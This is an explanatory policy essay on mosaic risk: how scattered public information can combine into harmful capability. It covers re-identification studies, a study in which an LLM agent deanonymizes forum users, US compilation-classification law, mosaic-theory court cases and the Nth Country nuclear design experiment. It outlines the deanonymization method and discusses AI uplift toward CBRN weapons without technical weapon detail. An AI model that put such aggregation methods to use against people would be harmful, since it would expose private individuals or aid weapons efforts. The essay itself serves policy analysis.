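# Mosaic risk: how AI models could assemble unclassified information into weapons capability

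## What mosaic risk is, and what language models change

Mosaic risk, also called aggregation risk, is the danger that someone could combine individually harmless pieces of information into a harmful capability. Governments have long applied the idea to military secrets, and privacy researchers to personal records. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) policy because much of the science behind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is also used in medicine, farming and energy, and is available in public libraries and databases. AI models can search and connect that material far faster than a person can. How much closer this brings anyone to a weapon is disputed, and depends on what the pieces are, how hard they are to combine and what else a weapon requires.

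The US government has had a working definition of mosaic risk since 2013. *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013), a memorandum to federal agencies on publishing their data, described a "mosaic effect" in which a dataset that poses no risk in isolation can pose one "when combined with other available information". This covered both the identification of individuals and threats to security. Before releasing anything sensitive, agencies were to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". They cannot follow that instruction literally, because nobody knows everything that has been published.

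*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) pointed out that the idea is uncontroversial as a statement of fact. People disagree when it is used as an argument. In court, the US government uses it, under the name "mosaic theory", to justify withholding a harmless item because an adversary could combine it with others. Most of the disagreement is about how likely a mosaic is and how much harm it would do, and we can infer almost nothing about either from the fact that one is possible in principle.

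A mosaic differs from a leak, in which someone with access releases a secret and that one release causes the harm. A mosaic needs no insider, and every author whose work goes into it may have published lawfully and for good reasons. It also differs from a single dangerous document, which a person only needs to locate, and which a publisher can take down to remove much of the problem. Mosaics are harder to distinguish from new discoveries. An experiment adds a fact that nobody had, while a mosaic only arranges and reasons from published facts, but that reasoning sometimes yields a conclusion that nobody had drawn. A workable test for a mosaic is whether a patient reader with all the pieces and no laboratory could have reached the same conclusion.

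### How a whole exceeds its parts

Linking two facts can reveal a secret. A hospital record without a name and an electoral roll without diagnoses are each fairly harmless alone, but anyone who can match them on a shared detail learns a named person's diagnosis. Withholding either file prevents the match.

In other cases, scattered pieces of information add up to a complete plan. Someone could build a wooden boat from a dozen magazine articles, one on the frame, another on sealing the hull, another on rigging. The articles reveal no secret, even when read together, but they give the reader a full set of instructions that work together. Withholding one article may achieve little, since another magazine has probably covered the same step.

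Known facts can also let a reader infer a missing one. Suppose an office publishes a total payroll of $150,000 for three employees and lists two of the salaries, $40,000 and $50,000. Anyone can work out that the third salary is $60,000. To keep it secret, the office would also have to withhold one of the other figures, even if that figure is harmless on its own. Similarly, removing dangerous passages from the text an AI model learns from may not make the model safe, because the remaining text may imply what was removed.

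### Naming people from three harmless details

Privacy research offers a well-quantified example. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census summaries to estimate that 87 percent of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million, had a combination of five-digit ZIP code, birth date and sex that nobody else shared. None of these three details alone identifies an ordinary person.

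For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Two sexes, five postcodes and 365 birthdays over a hundred years make 365,000 possible combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters. If those voters were spread randomly across the combinations, about 86 percent would share theirs with no one else. The true share would be lower because real voters cluster by age and neighbourhood. At the time, 44 states required the collection of hospital data, which often included patients' postcode, birth date and sex but not their names. Matching these details to the voter list could supply the names. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney's earliest success was identifying the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

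*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) tried to reproduce the 87 percent figure but got 63 percent for the 2000 census and 61 percent for 1990. Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected that the coarser age tables for postcodes in the 1990 census contributed to it. His own method is public and repeatable, so the lower figure is safer to use. The result also depends heavily on the precision of a single piece of information. The share of people who are unique falls to 4.2 percent with month and year of birth instead of the full date, and to 0.2 percent with the year alone.

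A person whose details are unique can also still be hard to identify. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a test in which Sweeney and her team tried to identify volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. About 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given all three details, and Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42 percent. The project holding the data confirmed 97 percent of the names, allowing for nicknames. Even in this very favourable case, the share named was lower than the census estimates. One plausible reason is that a match needs a second file with the same person in it, and not everybody is in a voter roll or another public record.

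### Why dispersal protects

Sweeney's match was easy because the two files shared three columns. Related findings in published science are much harder to match because they are scattered across journals and decades, they use different vocabularies, and no index lists which ones belong together.

The work of checking documents in combination grows faster than the number of documents. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and about 166 million triples. A person who judged one pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a little over four years to check every pair. At the same rate, the triples would take almost 1,400 years. Doubling the number of documents doubles the reading, but it roughly quadruples the number of pairs and increases the number of triples about eightfold.

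In practice, nobody compares every pair. An expert discards most of the thousand documents on sight, and if twenty are left, they form only 190 pairs, which can be checked in an afternoon. The arithmetic therefore describes a novice's task better than an expert's. Dispersal most hinders people who don't know which twenty to keep, and they are also the people weapons policy has mostly relied on dispersal to stop. A state with its own specialists never faced the full difficulty.

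### What a language model does to each cost

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text. Developers adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well, then train it further to answer questions. It can draw on what it learned in training and on any text that a user or search tool gives it. When developers give a model tools such as web search and let it take many steps on its own, they call it an agent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the leading systems can query and synthesise large bodies of text, analyse technical material and help plan scientific work in several steps, though their performance remains uneven.

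The best evidence on the cost of finding things again comes from work on identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. These users had not tried to hide, and the researchers warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publication, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

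A second experiment in the same work separates finding candidates from judging their relevance. The task was to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, at a setting where 99 percent of guesses were right. An older statistical method recovered 0.1 percent of the true matches. A search that used a language model to summarise and compare profiles recovered 4.4 percent. When a model also reasoned over the shortlist and picked the most likely candidate, the share rose to 45.1 percent. Most of the gain came from sorting candidates the search had already found, as an expert does when cutting a thousand documents to twenty.

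Lermen and colleagues do not claim that the models beat a skilled human investigator. The models use the same clues an investigator would, but at a lower cost. People were previously protected by what the paper calls practical obscurity, meaning that exposure was always possible but too expensive to carry out widely. The parallel with weapons is real but limited. A name is a single answer that can be checked to some extent against the matching record, whereas a technical plan has many parts, and reading more text may not show which of them is wrong.

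Translation between specialisms is harder to measure. A physiologist and an engineer may describe the same quantity in different words and units, and a model trained on the writings of both can restate one for the other in seconds. This removes an obstacle, since a reader cannot connect two papers without understanding both. The restatement may, however, omit caveats that a specialist would consider essential.

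Models probably save the least work in resolving contradictions. When two papers report different results, either the conditions differed or one paper is wrong, and a specialist often knows which from unpublished experience. A model has the text of both papers but not that experience. It can explain the disagreement clearly if a user asks, but it can also produce a smooth answer that hides it.

Models differ most from search engines in their ability to fill gaps in information. A Canisius University blog post gives a toy example. Its author invented two creatures, Omigars and Drevils, described each in a separate text, and asked ChatGPT a question that needed both texts. ChatGPT replied that Omigars might not take well to Drevils, since Drevils bark, a conclusion that neither text contained. The example proves little about hard science, but it shows why screening documents one at a time cannot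 determine what a model will produce from them together. When no true inference is available, a model may fill the gap with something plausible but false.

### Where errors put the cost back

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured where such errors occur in ordinary research. Kosmos is an AI system that alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers per run. Its developers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists judged 82.1 percent of the statements drawn from the literature to be accurate, but only 57.9 percent of those that synthesised findings into an interpretation. These percentages work out at 23 of 28 and 11 of 19, so the samples are very small, and the developers were assessing their own product. AI systems have also improved since late 2025. The difference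 between the two rates is more useful than the rates themselves, and it fits the expectation that combining facts produces errors more often than reporting them.

This makes a mosaic less reliable, because a mosaic consists of syntheses and their errors compound. Suppose a plan depends on five statements, each independently right at the rate in the Kosmos test. The chance that all five are right is about 37 percent if they come straight from the literature and less than 7 percent if they are syntheses.

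Errors also bring back some of the search work. If a model screened all 499,500 pairs from the thousand documents and wrongly flagged one in a hundred as promising, it would produce nearly 5,000 false leads. At an hour each, a person would need two and a half working years to clear them. A specialist could dismiss many at a glance, but a novice could not, and the novice's only available check may be to try the thing out, which takes materials and time and risks injury or discovery. So a model can sharply reduce the work of assembly and still leave a novice with leads they are badly placed to check. Better models shrink this problem, and models can do some of the checking too, but I would be surprised if text alone ever replaced all of the testing.

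### From information to use

Obtaining information is only one of the steps in carrying out an attack. Someone must intend harm, obtain the information, get the materials, do the work with enough skill, and use the weapon. Failure at any step ends the attempt. For someone who already intends harm, the chance of building a working weapon is the chance of getting the information, times the chance of then getting the materials, times the chance of then doing the work properly. The numbers below are invented and describe no real weapon or group.

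| Invented case | Information | Materials | Execution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, without a model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Individual, better information only | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Individual, better information and some help with the work | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Well-equipped group, without a model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| Well-equipped group, better information only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.648 |

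Raising information from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the individual four times as likely to succeed, but the chance of success stays below one in a hundred. Even perfect information would raise it only to one in a hundred. People who worry about AI tend to quote the fourfold increase from this calculation, while people who don't worry tend to quote the low probability. Which figure matters more depends on how many people try and how bad one success would be. Among a thousand such individuals, the expected number of successes rises from two to eight. The Federation of American Scientists calculates risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, so a small probability of a very large disaster can still be a large risk.

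The last two rows matter as much as the first two. A mosaic is most dangerous when a group already has laboratories and supplies and lacks little besides information. Information is then the bottleneck, so the same improvement makes success probable instead of unlikely.

Multiplying the steps also makes them look more separate than they are, because a model that explains a procedure can also help with execution by answering questions when the procedure fails. How much it can help depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not fully convey. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* identifies this as the nearest danger. It says that models can help inexperienced users troubleshoot and can stand in for knowledge that once took decades to acquire, while physical bottlenecks "still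 matter, but they are weakening". However, a system that produces text can pass on only the tacit knowledge that an expert could have put into words if asked, which may be a good deal but excludes manual skill that comes only with practice.

The right measure here is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. The 0.2 in the first row stands for those other resources, such as a library, a search engine and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. A model's correct answer provides no uplift if the user would have found it in an hour anyway. Researchers have tried to measure uplift directly in biology through trials with novices.

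The hardest step differs among the four weapon classes. Analysts usually see the main barriers to chemical weapons as obtaining controlled ingredients and producing and spreading an agent in quantity. For biological weapons, the main barrier is skilled laboratory work, where tacit knowledge matters most. For radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, it is obtaining a strong enough source. For nuclear weapons, it is obtaining fissile material, which takes an industrial effort to make and which states guard closely. Better information alone therefore helps least where material is the obstacle. The boundary between knowing how to make a weapon and being able to make it is most debatable for biological weapons.

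That the pieces were public settles little about a particular case if professionals spent years assembling them, or if the finished whole still lacked the one thing that mattered. Four questions bring this out, whether the case concerns a court, a terrorist group or a language model:

1. Which pieces were public?
2. Who put them together, and at what cost?
3. What did the whole give?
4. What was still missing?

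## When US law treats a collection of unclassified facts as secret

Secrecy law mostly deals with single items. An official decides whether releasing a document would do damage and marks it accordingly. US officials depart from this in two ways. Under classification by compilation, they classify a collection of unclassified items because together the items reveal something that none reveals alone, though each item stays unclassified. Under the mosaic theory, they withhold a single item because someone could combine it with other information to learn something harmful. Most of the legal trouble arises because this combination is usually only a prediction, whereas a classified compilation is a file that somebody can open and check.

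### The compilation clause

The rule on compilations is section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), under which federal agencies classify national security information. The order still appears to be in force. No president seems to have replaced it, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, links to the National Archives' copy as the text that governs classification. The Federation of American Scientists found the same words in the previous order, and reported that in July 2008 the Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation more often because of the volume of data on its networks.

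Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information". Under those standards, the decision must come from an official with original classification authority, the power to classify information for the first time. The government must own, produce or control the information, and its subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include foreign relations, weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

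Suppose the State Department is holding secret talks with the invented country of Norland, and its protocol office has three unclassified notes on file. The notes are a booking for forty hotel rooms from 3 to 5 May, an order for sheet music for Norland's anthem, and a reservation for a room where two delegations can negotiate. A clerk who puts them in one folder can see that Norland's negotiators are coming on 3 May. Foreign relations is a listed category of classifiable information, and the official can describe the damage disclosure would cause, because Norland has threatened to call off the talks if they become public. The official may therefore classify the folder, since no single note gives the country, the date and the purpose.

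The rule for collections would not apply if this example were slightly different. If the two governments had already announced the talks, disclosure would do no damage, so the collection would not meet the ordinary standards for classification. If the hotel booking named "the Norland negotiating team", that note alone would reveal the secret, and the official would have to classify the booking itself.

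The clause can stop the government from releasing a mosaic it has assembled, but not prevent others from assembling the same one. A journalist might learn the same three facts from the hotel, the music shop and a caterer. The order does not cover the journalist's notes, because the government neither produced nor controls them. It also does not cover a chatbot's answer to a private user built from public sources, although the born-secret doctrine, as written, extends further for nuclear weapon design.

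### The case against classifying compilations

This gap was Quist's main complaint in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a study first prepared for the Department of Energy in 1991. Quist argued that an adversary who can get the pieces can also compile them, so classifying the compilation burdens the government without keeping the information secret. It also damages the credibility of the whole classification system by labelling things secret when they obviously are not. He preferred the department's "keystone principle", which requires officials who divide classified information into parts to keep at least one key part classified. In the Norland case, that could mean classifying the order for sheet music and leaving the other notes unclassified.

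Quist also argued, less convincingly, that because an unclassified item does no damage by definition, no number of them can do damage together. This assumes that the damage from a collection is the sum of the damage from each item, but in the payroll example, figures that were harmless separately revealed a secret salary. This objection doesn't defeat the keystone principle, under which the official would withhold one of the figures. However, the principle works only if the official foresees the combination before the pieces are released.

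His rule also covered only mechanical compilations, such as an alphabetical directory that a clerk could produce. A compiler who uses expert judgement to choose the items, or comments on them, adds information of their own, and Quist thought a different rule should apply. NASA's regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), makes a similar distinction by defining a compilation as an aggregate of items that already exist. An analyst's written conclusion is arguably more than that, and an official could classify it in the ordinary way. A language model that picks twenty relevant papers from a thousand and explains how they fit together is compiling as an expert would, and anyone with access to the model can ask it to do this.

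Officials who accept the clause still have to decide how many unclassified facts make a classified compilation. Quist considered a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. That leaves unclear whether a list of 23 locations, or of 498, is classified. Some guidance on communications equipment used the phrase "substantially complete", which one official could read as 75 percent and another as 99 percent.

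A dispute over a classified compilation of unclassified facts reached a federal court in 1976. For several years the Defense Department had issued indexes of the titles of its technical reports. It then began to classify the indexes because the titles together showed where military research was heading. Every title was unclassified, and the department had compiled them itself. The index did not include the content of the reports, some of which were classified. The court ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries, which meant every title, and the department released the whole index. The court did not decide whether the classification had been proper.

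### How the mosaic theory entered the courts

Marchetti, a former CIA officer, wanted to write about the agency. The CIA asked a court to order him to submit his work for review, citing the secrecy agreements he had signed. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court largely agreed with the CIA. It held that the agency could stop him from publishing classified information he had learned in the job, but not unclassified material or anything the government had already disclosed. The judges declined to review whether the CIA had classified particular items correctly. They reasoned that something that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view of the scene, and that courts lack that view.

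*Halkin v. Helms* (1978) supplied the mosaic image. Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's (NSA) interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm or deny whose messages the agency had acquired, arguing that the answer would show foreign governments which channels the NSA was watching and which people were of interest to it. The trial judge accepted this argument for one programme but rejected it for another, about which congressional investigators had already revealed a good deal. The appeals court upheld the secrecy for both, and said that intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger adventure.

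The Supreme Court took up this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Two requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The agency withheld all the researchers' names and those of 21 institutions under FOIA's exemption for records that another statute protects, in this case a law on intelligence sources. The Court allowed the CIA to withhold both sets of names, accepting that an informed observer who knew the university could work out who the researcher was. This mosaic is the easiest to assess of those in these cases because the Court identified the piece of information, the inference and the secret.

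After the September 2001 attacks, the chief immigration judge closed every deportation hearing in cases the government labelled "special interest". Newspapers sued in two parts of the country. In both cases, the government argued that routine details about the detainees could show terrorist groups how the investigation worked and whom it had missed. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (August 2002), the Sixth Circuit ruled the blanket closure unconstitutional. The judges accepted that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest, but objected to closing all the hearings without findings in each case. They also warned that the mosaic argument had no limit, since it would justify closing criminal trials as well.

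Six weeks later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the Third Circuit upheld the same closures by two votes to one. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* highlights the court's central reasoning that information given at a hearing could help terrorists evade detection, while information missing from it could reveal "what the investigation has not yet discovered". On this view, a public hearing is dangerous whatever anyone says in it. The Supreme Court never settled the conflict. In 2003, in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*, the D.C. Circuit applied the theory again, letting the government withhold information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks.

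The two 2002 courts largely agreed about how intelligence works but disagreed about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a mosaic was likely. None of the opinions from 1972 to 2003 describes an adversary who had put the pieces together, so nobody could say what the assembly would have required or what would still have been missing.

### Why a mosaic claim is hard to refute

David Pozen set out the main criticism in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, whose abstract appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. He accepted the theory as a description of intelligence gathering but objected to how agencies used it, especially after 2001, when they began to assert it more aggressively. He argued that their mosaic claims could not be falsified, conflicted with the text and purpose of FOIA, and invited abuse and overbreadth. Pozen wanted judges to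 examine these claims more closely, but acknowledged that precedent was against him.

Suppose an agency refuses to release a parking record because a hostile reader could combine it with other information and learn something harmful. A requester could disprove this only by showing that no other information, published or secret, would reveal something harmful when combined with the record, which nobody can do. Waiting doesn't settle the matter either. If nothing bad happens after the agency withholds the record, it can credit the withholding, and if nothing bad happens after a release, the adversary may not have found the other pieces yet. Someone could test a narrower claim, such as that the record and two named reports together reveal one particular fact, by reading the three together.

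FOIA requires agencies to disclose records unless they can give reasons for an exception, so a mosaic claim that fits any record conflicts with the Act by making withholding the norm. Charles Davis, a journalism professor interviewed in Defense Media Network's *Government Secrecy and "Mosaic Theory"*, said that under the theory the government needs little proof and only has to "tell a good story". He thought some uses were justified, particularly in defence and intelligence, but he was alarmed by the theory's spread to bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Interior Department.

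Jaffer distinguishes the mosaic theory as a description from the theory as an argument, which needs more proof. Even if the description is true, it does not justify withholding a particular fact without some estimate of likelihood and harm. Jaffer also noticed that officials use the same premise to justify withholding records, as in *Sims*, silencing people, as in *Marchetti*, and collecting information that citizens would rather keep private.

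Citizens can also use the mosaic premise against the government. Just Security argued that if scattered records reveal a whole life, the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records raises the same concern and should be subject to the constitutional limits on searches. A federal judge used this reasoning in *Klayman v. Obama*. The law professor Orin Kerr asked how a court would know when a mosaic had formed, which is the same problem as with the missile silos.

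The government answers Pozen by arguing that judges are the wrong people to examine mosaic claims. In *Sims* the Supreme Court said that the head of the CIA knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. Proving the danger would also help an adversary, because to show how a record completes a mosaic, an agency has to name the other pieces and the secret.

Judges can address the reasonable worry about disclosure by reading an agency's explanation in private, but they seldom do. Foster (2026), in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, notes that courts in national security cases usually rule without inspecting the documents or letting requesters seek evidence. Foster, a Department of War lawyer writing in a personal capacity, is not an obvious opponent of official secrecy. Most refusals never reach a judge. Agencies received about 1.5 million FOIA requests in the 2024 financial year,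 and requesters filed 889 lawsuits in the calendar year, roughly one for every 1,700 requests.

The argument that assessing a mosaic requires seeing the whole picture gives more reason to doubt judges than to trust officials, because the picture includes everything published elsewhere as well as the agency's secrets, and officials don't know all of it either. Courts can at least require a proper explanation. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), as summarised by Justia, a requester had asked the FBI for records of its own thinking about the mosaic theory. The D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling for the FBI because the bureau had not adequately explained how it handled the files, but the decision did not change the theory itself.

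### What better AI does to the argument

The expense of combining scattered records used to put a rough limit on the mosaic theory, because it was much more believable that a foreign intelligence service would do it than a lone stranger. Language models weaken that limit. An agent that can identify forum users by name for a few dollars per attempt makes the government's prediction that someone will combine the records more plausible than it was in 1978 or 2002.

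Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. She argues that AI can combine separate FOIA releases to reconstruct sensitive law enforcement information, and that agencies cannot easily guard against this because requesters do not have to say why they want the records. The mechanism is credible, but policy should depend on how often it would produce anything harmful.

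The same progress removes the limit on which documents the theory covers. In a file of 1,000 unclassified documents, each document belongs to 498,501 groups of three. Suppose, for illustration, that one group in a million is harmful and that the groups are independent. Any given document then has about a 39 percent chance of belonging to at least one harmful group. In a file of 2,000 documents, the chance is about 86 percent. An official could then truthfully say that most of the documents form part of a dangerous mosaic, but this would no longer distinguish the documents worth withholding from the rest.

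It is more useful to ask how much harder the harmful inference becomes without the disputed document, and models could help both the government and its critics answer that. An agency could give a model the public record, ask it to work out the secret, and then repeat the test with the document added. If the model succeeds only with the document, the agency has evidence it can show a judge in private. If the model succeeds both times, withholding the document achieves little. If it fails both times, the agency's claim is weaker, though a better model or an adversary with private information might still succeed. The test would force the agency to name the inference it fears, which courts have often not required, but it would not make every mosaic claim falsifiable.

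Simmons proposes that agencies use AI tools to assess disclosure risks before they release records. Whether that helps depends on what the tools look for. A tool that only searches for possible combinations will find a great many, and officials will have to judge each one. Under the executive order, an employee without classification authority who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. At that rate, about 160 a day, the nearly 5,000 false leads from screening a thousand documents in pairs would take the entire government about a month to decide.

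CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon wants Congress to let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a broad category of unclassified material that the government considers too sensitive to circulate freely. Common Dreams' *Congress Urged to Reject Pentagon Effort to 'Hide Unclassified Information'* adds that the military would have to find that the security risk outweighed the public interest. Officials would not have to show that a record reveals anything when combined with others, or claim that somebody might combine them. Press freedom groups object that the category is already so wide that the exemption would cover huge numbers of records. The Pentagon also withdrew unclassified reports from public access that year.

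## The Nth Country Experiment: a bomb design from public sources, 1964–1967

Judges who accepted the mosaic theory relied on a prediction that an adversary could put scattered facts together. The US government had tested that prediction for nuclear weapons. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, had young physicists try to design a bomb from published sources alone. The laboratory called the experiment a success, but most of the evidence for that is still secret, and the physicists produced only a design on paper.

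### The question and the rules

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, the experiment's name came from concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. Analysts had been asking which country would be the fourth to have them, and after France tested a bomb in 1960, they began asking about the "Nth". In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. If published science was enough to design a bomb, keeping designs secret would do little to prevent that.

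James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who coordinated the technical side of the experiment, reproduced its operating rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). The aim was to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. Its explosive power, or yield, had to be "militarily significant", which the rules explained only as meaning that a few such weapons should have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations. The participants could use any unclassified source, but had to be able to identify every one. They also had to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so the experiment did not test procurement or manufacture.

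David Dobson and David Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received physics doctorates in 1964, in subjects far from weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken only a one-semester one. Selden studied what he could of the subject before his job interview and was puzzled that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

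The physicists depended on senior laboratory staff, who knew how real weapons worked, for experiments and some of the computing. All technical communication was in writing, because a surprised expression could have shown the physicists that they had hit on something. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) wrote in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the staff answered only the exact question put to them. The three admitted that the staff sometimes behaved like the New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is heading the other way.

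The physicists were not completely isolated from the laboratory's weapons work. US law treats weapon design as secret no matter who works it out, so they had to work inside the laboratory's fence, and they kept a record of possible leaks. Once, a secretary hurried to collect seminar notices that had gone out before officials declassified them, and the physicists concluded that the seminar's subject mattered to the laboratory. Dobson remarked that colleagues' slips would have meant nothing coming from someone ignorant of weapons. They were informative because the speaker knew which facts were relevant, which a reader can't learn from a library catalogue. Officials have blacked out some of the incidents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the leaks helped.

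### Three person-years and a test on paper

The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year. The physicists finished their first complete design in December 1965 and a full report on the final design a year later, after repeatedly underestimating how long the remaining work would take. They spent about three person-years in total. They estimated that writing the final report took half a person-year, while Frank, introducing the 1969 report, attributed almost half the total to the final report and other documentation. The design itself therefore took roughly one and a half to two and a half person-years.

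The participants chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and said they could have submitted a design based on the other much sooner. Eby and Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, commented that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results.

In April 1967 Livermore physicists "tested" the design by calculating how the device would perform, without building it. They used computer codes that the participants had never had, and told them to treat the results as those of a real test. The supervising committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", in honour of N = 6. Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, in the style of a television news programme.

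People usually quote a verdict that was passed on by word of mouth. Dobson told an interviewer decades later that, after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank had said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". By his account, the physicists did not learn whether their design worked until then. This is hard to reconcile with the 1969 report, which says the laboratory gave them the test results in April 1967.

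### How good was the design?

*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), a magazine article based on interviews with Dobson and Selden, claimed that the three "could design a working atom bomb". In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, found no evidence for the word "working". He pointed to the few surviving sentences of Eby and Germain's review, in which they reported that the laboratory's calculations differed from two of the participants' numbers and that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". He guessed that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima. He also called Frank's remark fairly empty. It is certainly loose, because "the same order of magnitude" covers anything from about 5 to about 50 kilotons.

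Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken part of this case. Wellerstein had seen no sign that anyone except the participants expected the design to work. But in the 1969 report, Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was not classified. A State Department notice from the same period described "a workable nuclear weapons design". Neither document gives the standard for success, and the State Department was probably repeating what it had heard from Livermore. The design most likely met the laboratory's own test of credibility, but outsiders can't check its yield. Nobody tried to find out whether a device built to it would have performed as calculated.

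### Who else could have done it?

When an audience member at one briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers and staff to run calculations for them.

Their other advantage was knowing that a bomb was possible. In an interview quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Dobson called this their big advantage over the wartime scientists. A designer who knows that a solution exists can treat a bad result as a mistake to correct, while the wartime scientists had to consider that the whole idea might be wrong. Every later designer has known this too, so it limits comparisons with the 1940s more than comparisons with today.

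Some of the rules made the task harder than it would be for a real government. Frank thought the physicists lacked vital feedback because they could not explain and defend their ideas to talented colleagues. They spent much time wording their requests, and early on they delayed some for fear of looking foolish. It is unclear whether the help or the handicaps mattered more. The experiment shows that people like these could produce a credible design, but with one team and no comparison group, it can't show how often similar teams would fail.

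### Why the reading list is still secret

The sources were all unclassified, but the Department of Energy has withheld the entire four-page bibliography, saying that the reports contain Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. The National Security Archive infers that reviewers did not want to help anyone develop a weapon.

Selden, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), describes looking under one library subject after another and stumbling on useful articles and books. Someone with a finished list of these sources could skip that search, and would also benefit from the judgement of people who had spent years discovering what was useless. The 1969 report included questions about whether any document had been particularly misleading and what the physicists would now tell spies to steal. Officials released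 both questions but blacked out the answers.

The Livermore bibliography contains only what three trained people selected while solving a particular problem. By contrast, the Defense Department's index of report titles, which a court ordered it to release in 1976, listed everything, so a reader still had to decide what mattered. Under Quist's distinction between compilations by experts and by clerks, the bibliography is an expert's. The selection of sources is part of the secret, even though every source was public.

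Even the National Security Archive, which works to get records released, finds it hard to object to protecting design information. It has appealed deletions from the 1969 report, but on the narrower ground that the department may have withheld facts it had already released in the 1967 report.

### The Princeton paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate physics student at Princeton, repeated part of the exercise without a laboratory's support. He had read about Ted Taylor, a former weapon designer who argued that the only real barrier to a crude bomb was getting the nuclear material. Phillips wanted to support this argument by showing that an average student could design a bomb on paper. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him without sharing classified information.

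Phillips used declassified books and reports and worked out much of the physics himself. He also telephoned contractors and chemical companies under false pretences, so some of his information was not public in the ordinary sense. He handed in the paper in May, and Dyson gave it an A and took it out of circulation.

Nobody verified that the design would work. Dyson thought Phillips had mastered the relevant physics quickly, but later wrote that the design was "far too sketchy" for it to be meaningful to ask whether it would explode. He was frightened by the part of the paper describing how Phillips had found his information. Dyson wrote that it "gave me the shivers" that a twenty-year-old could collect it so quickly and easily.

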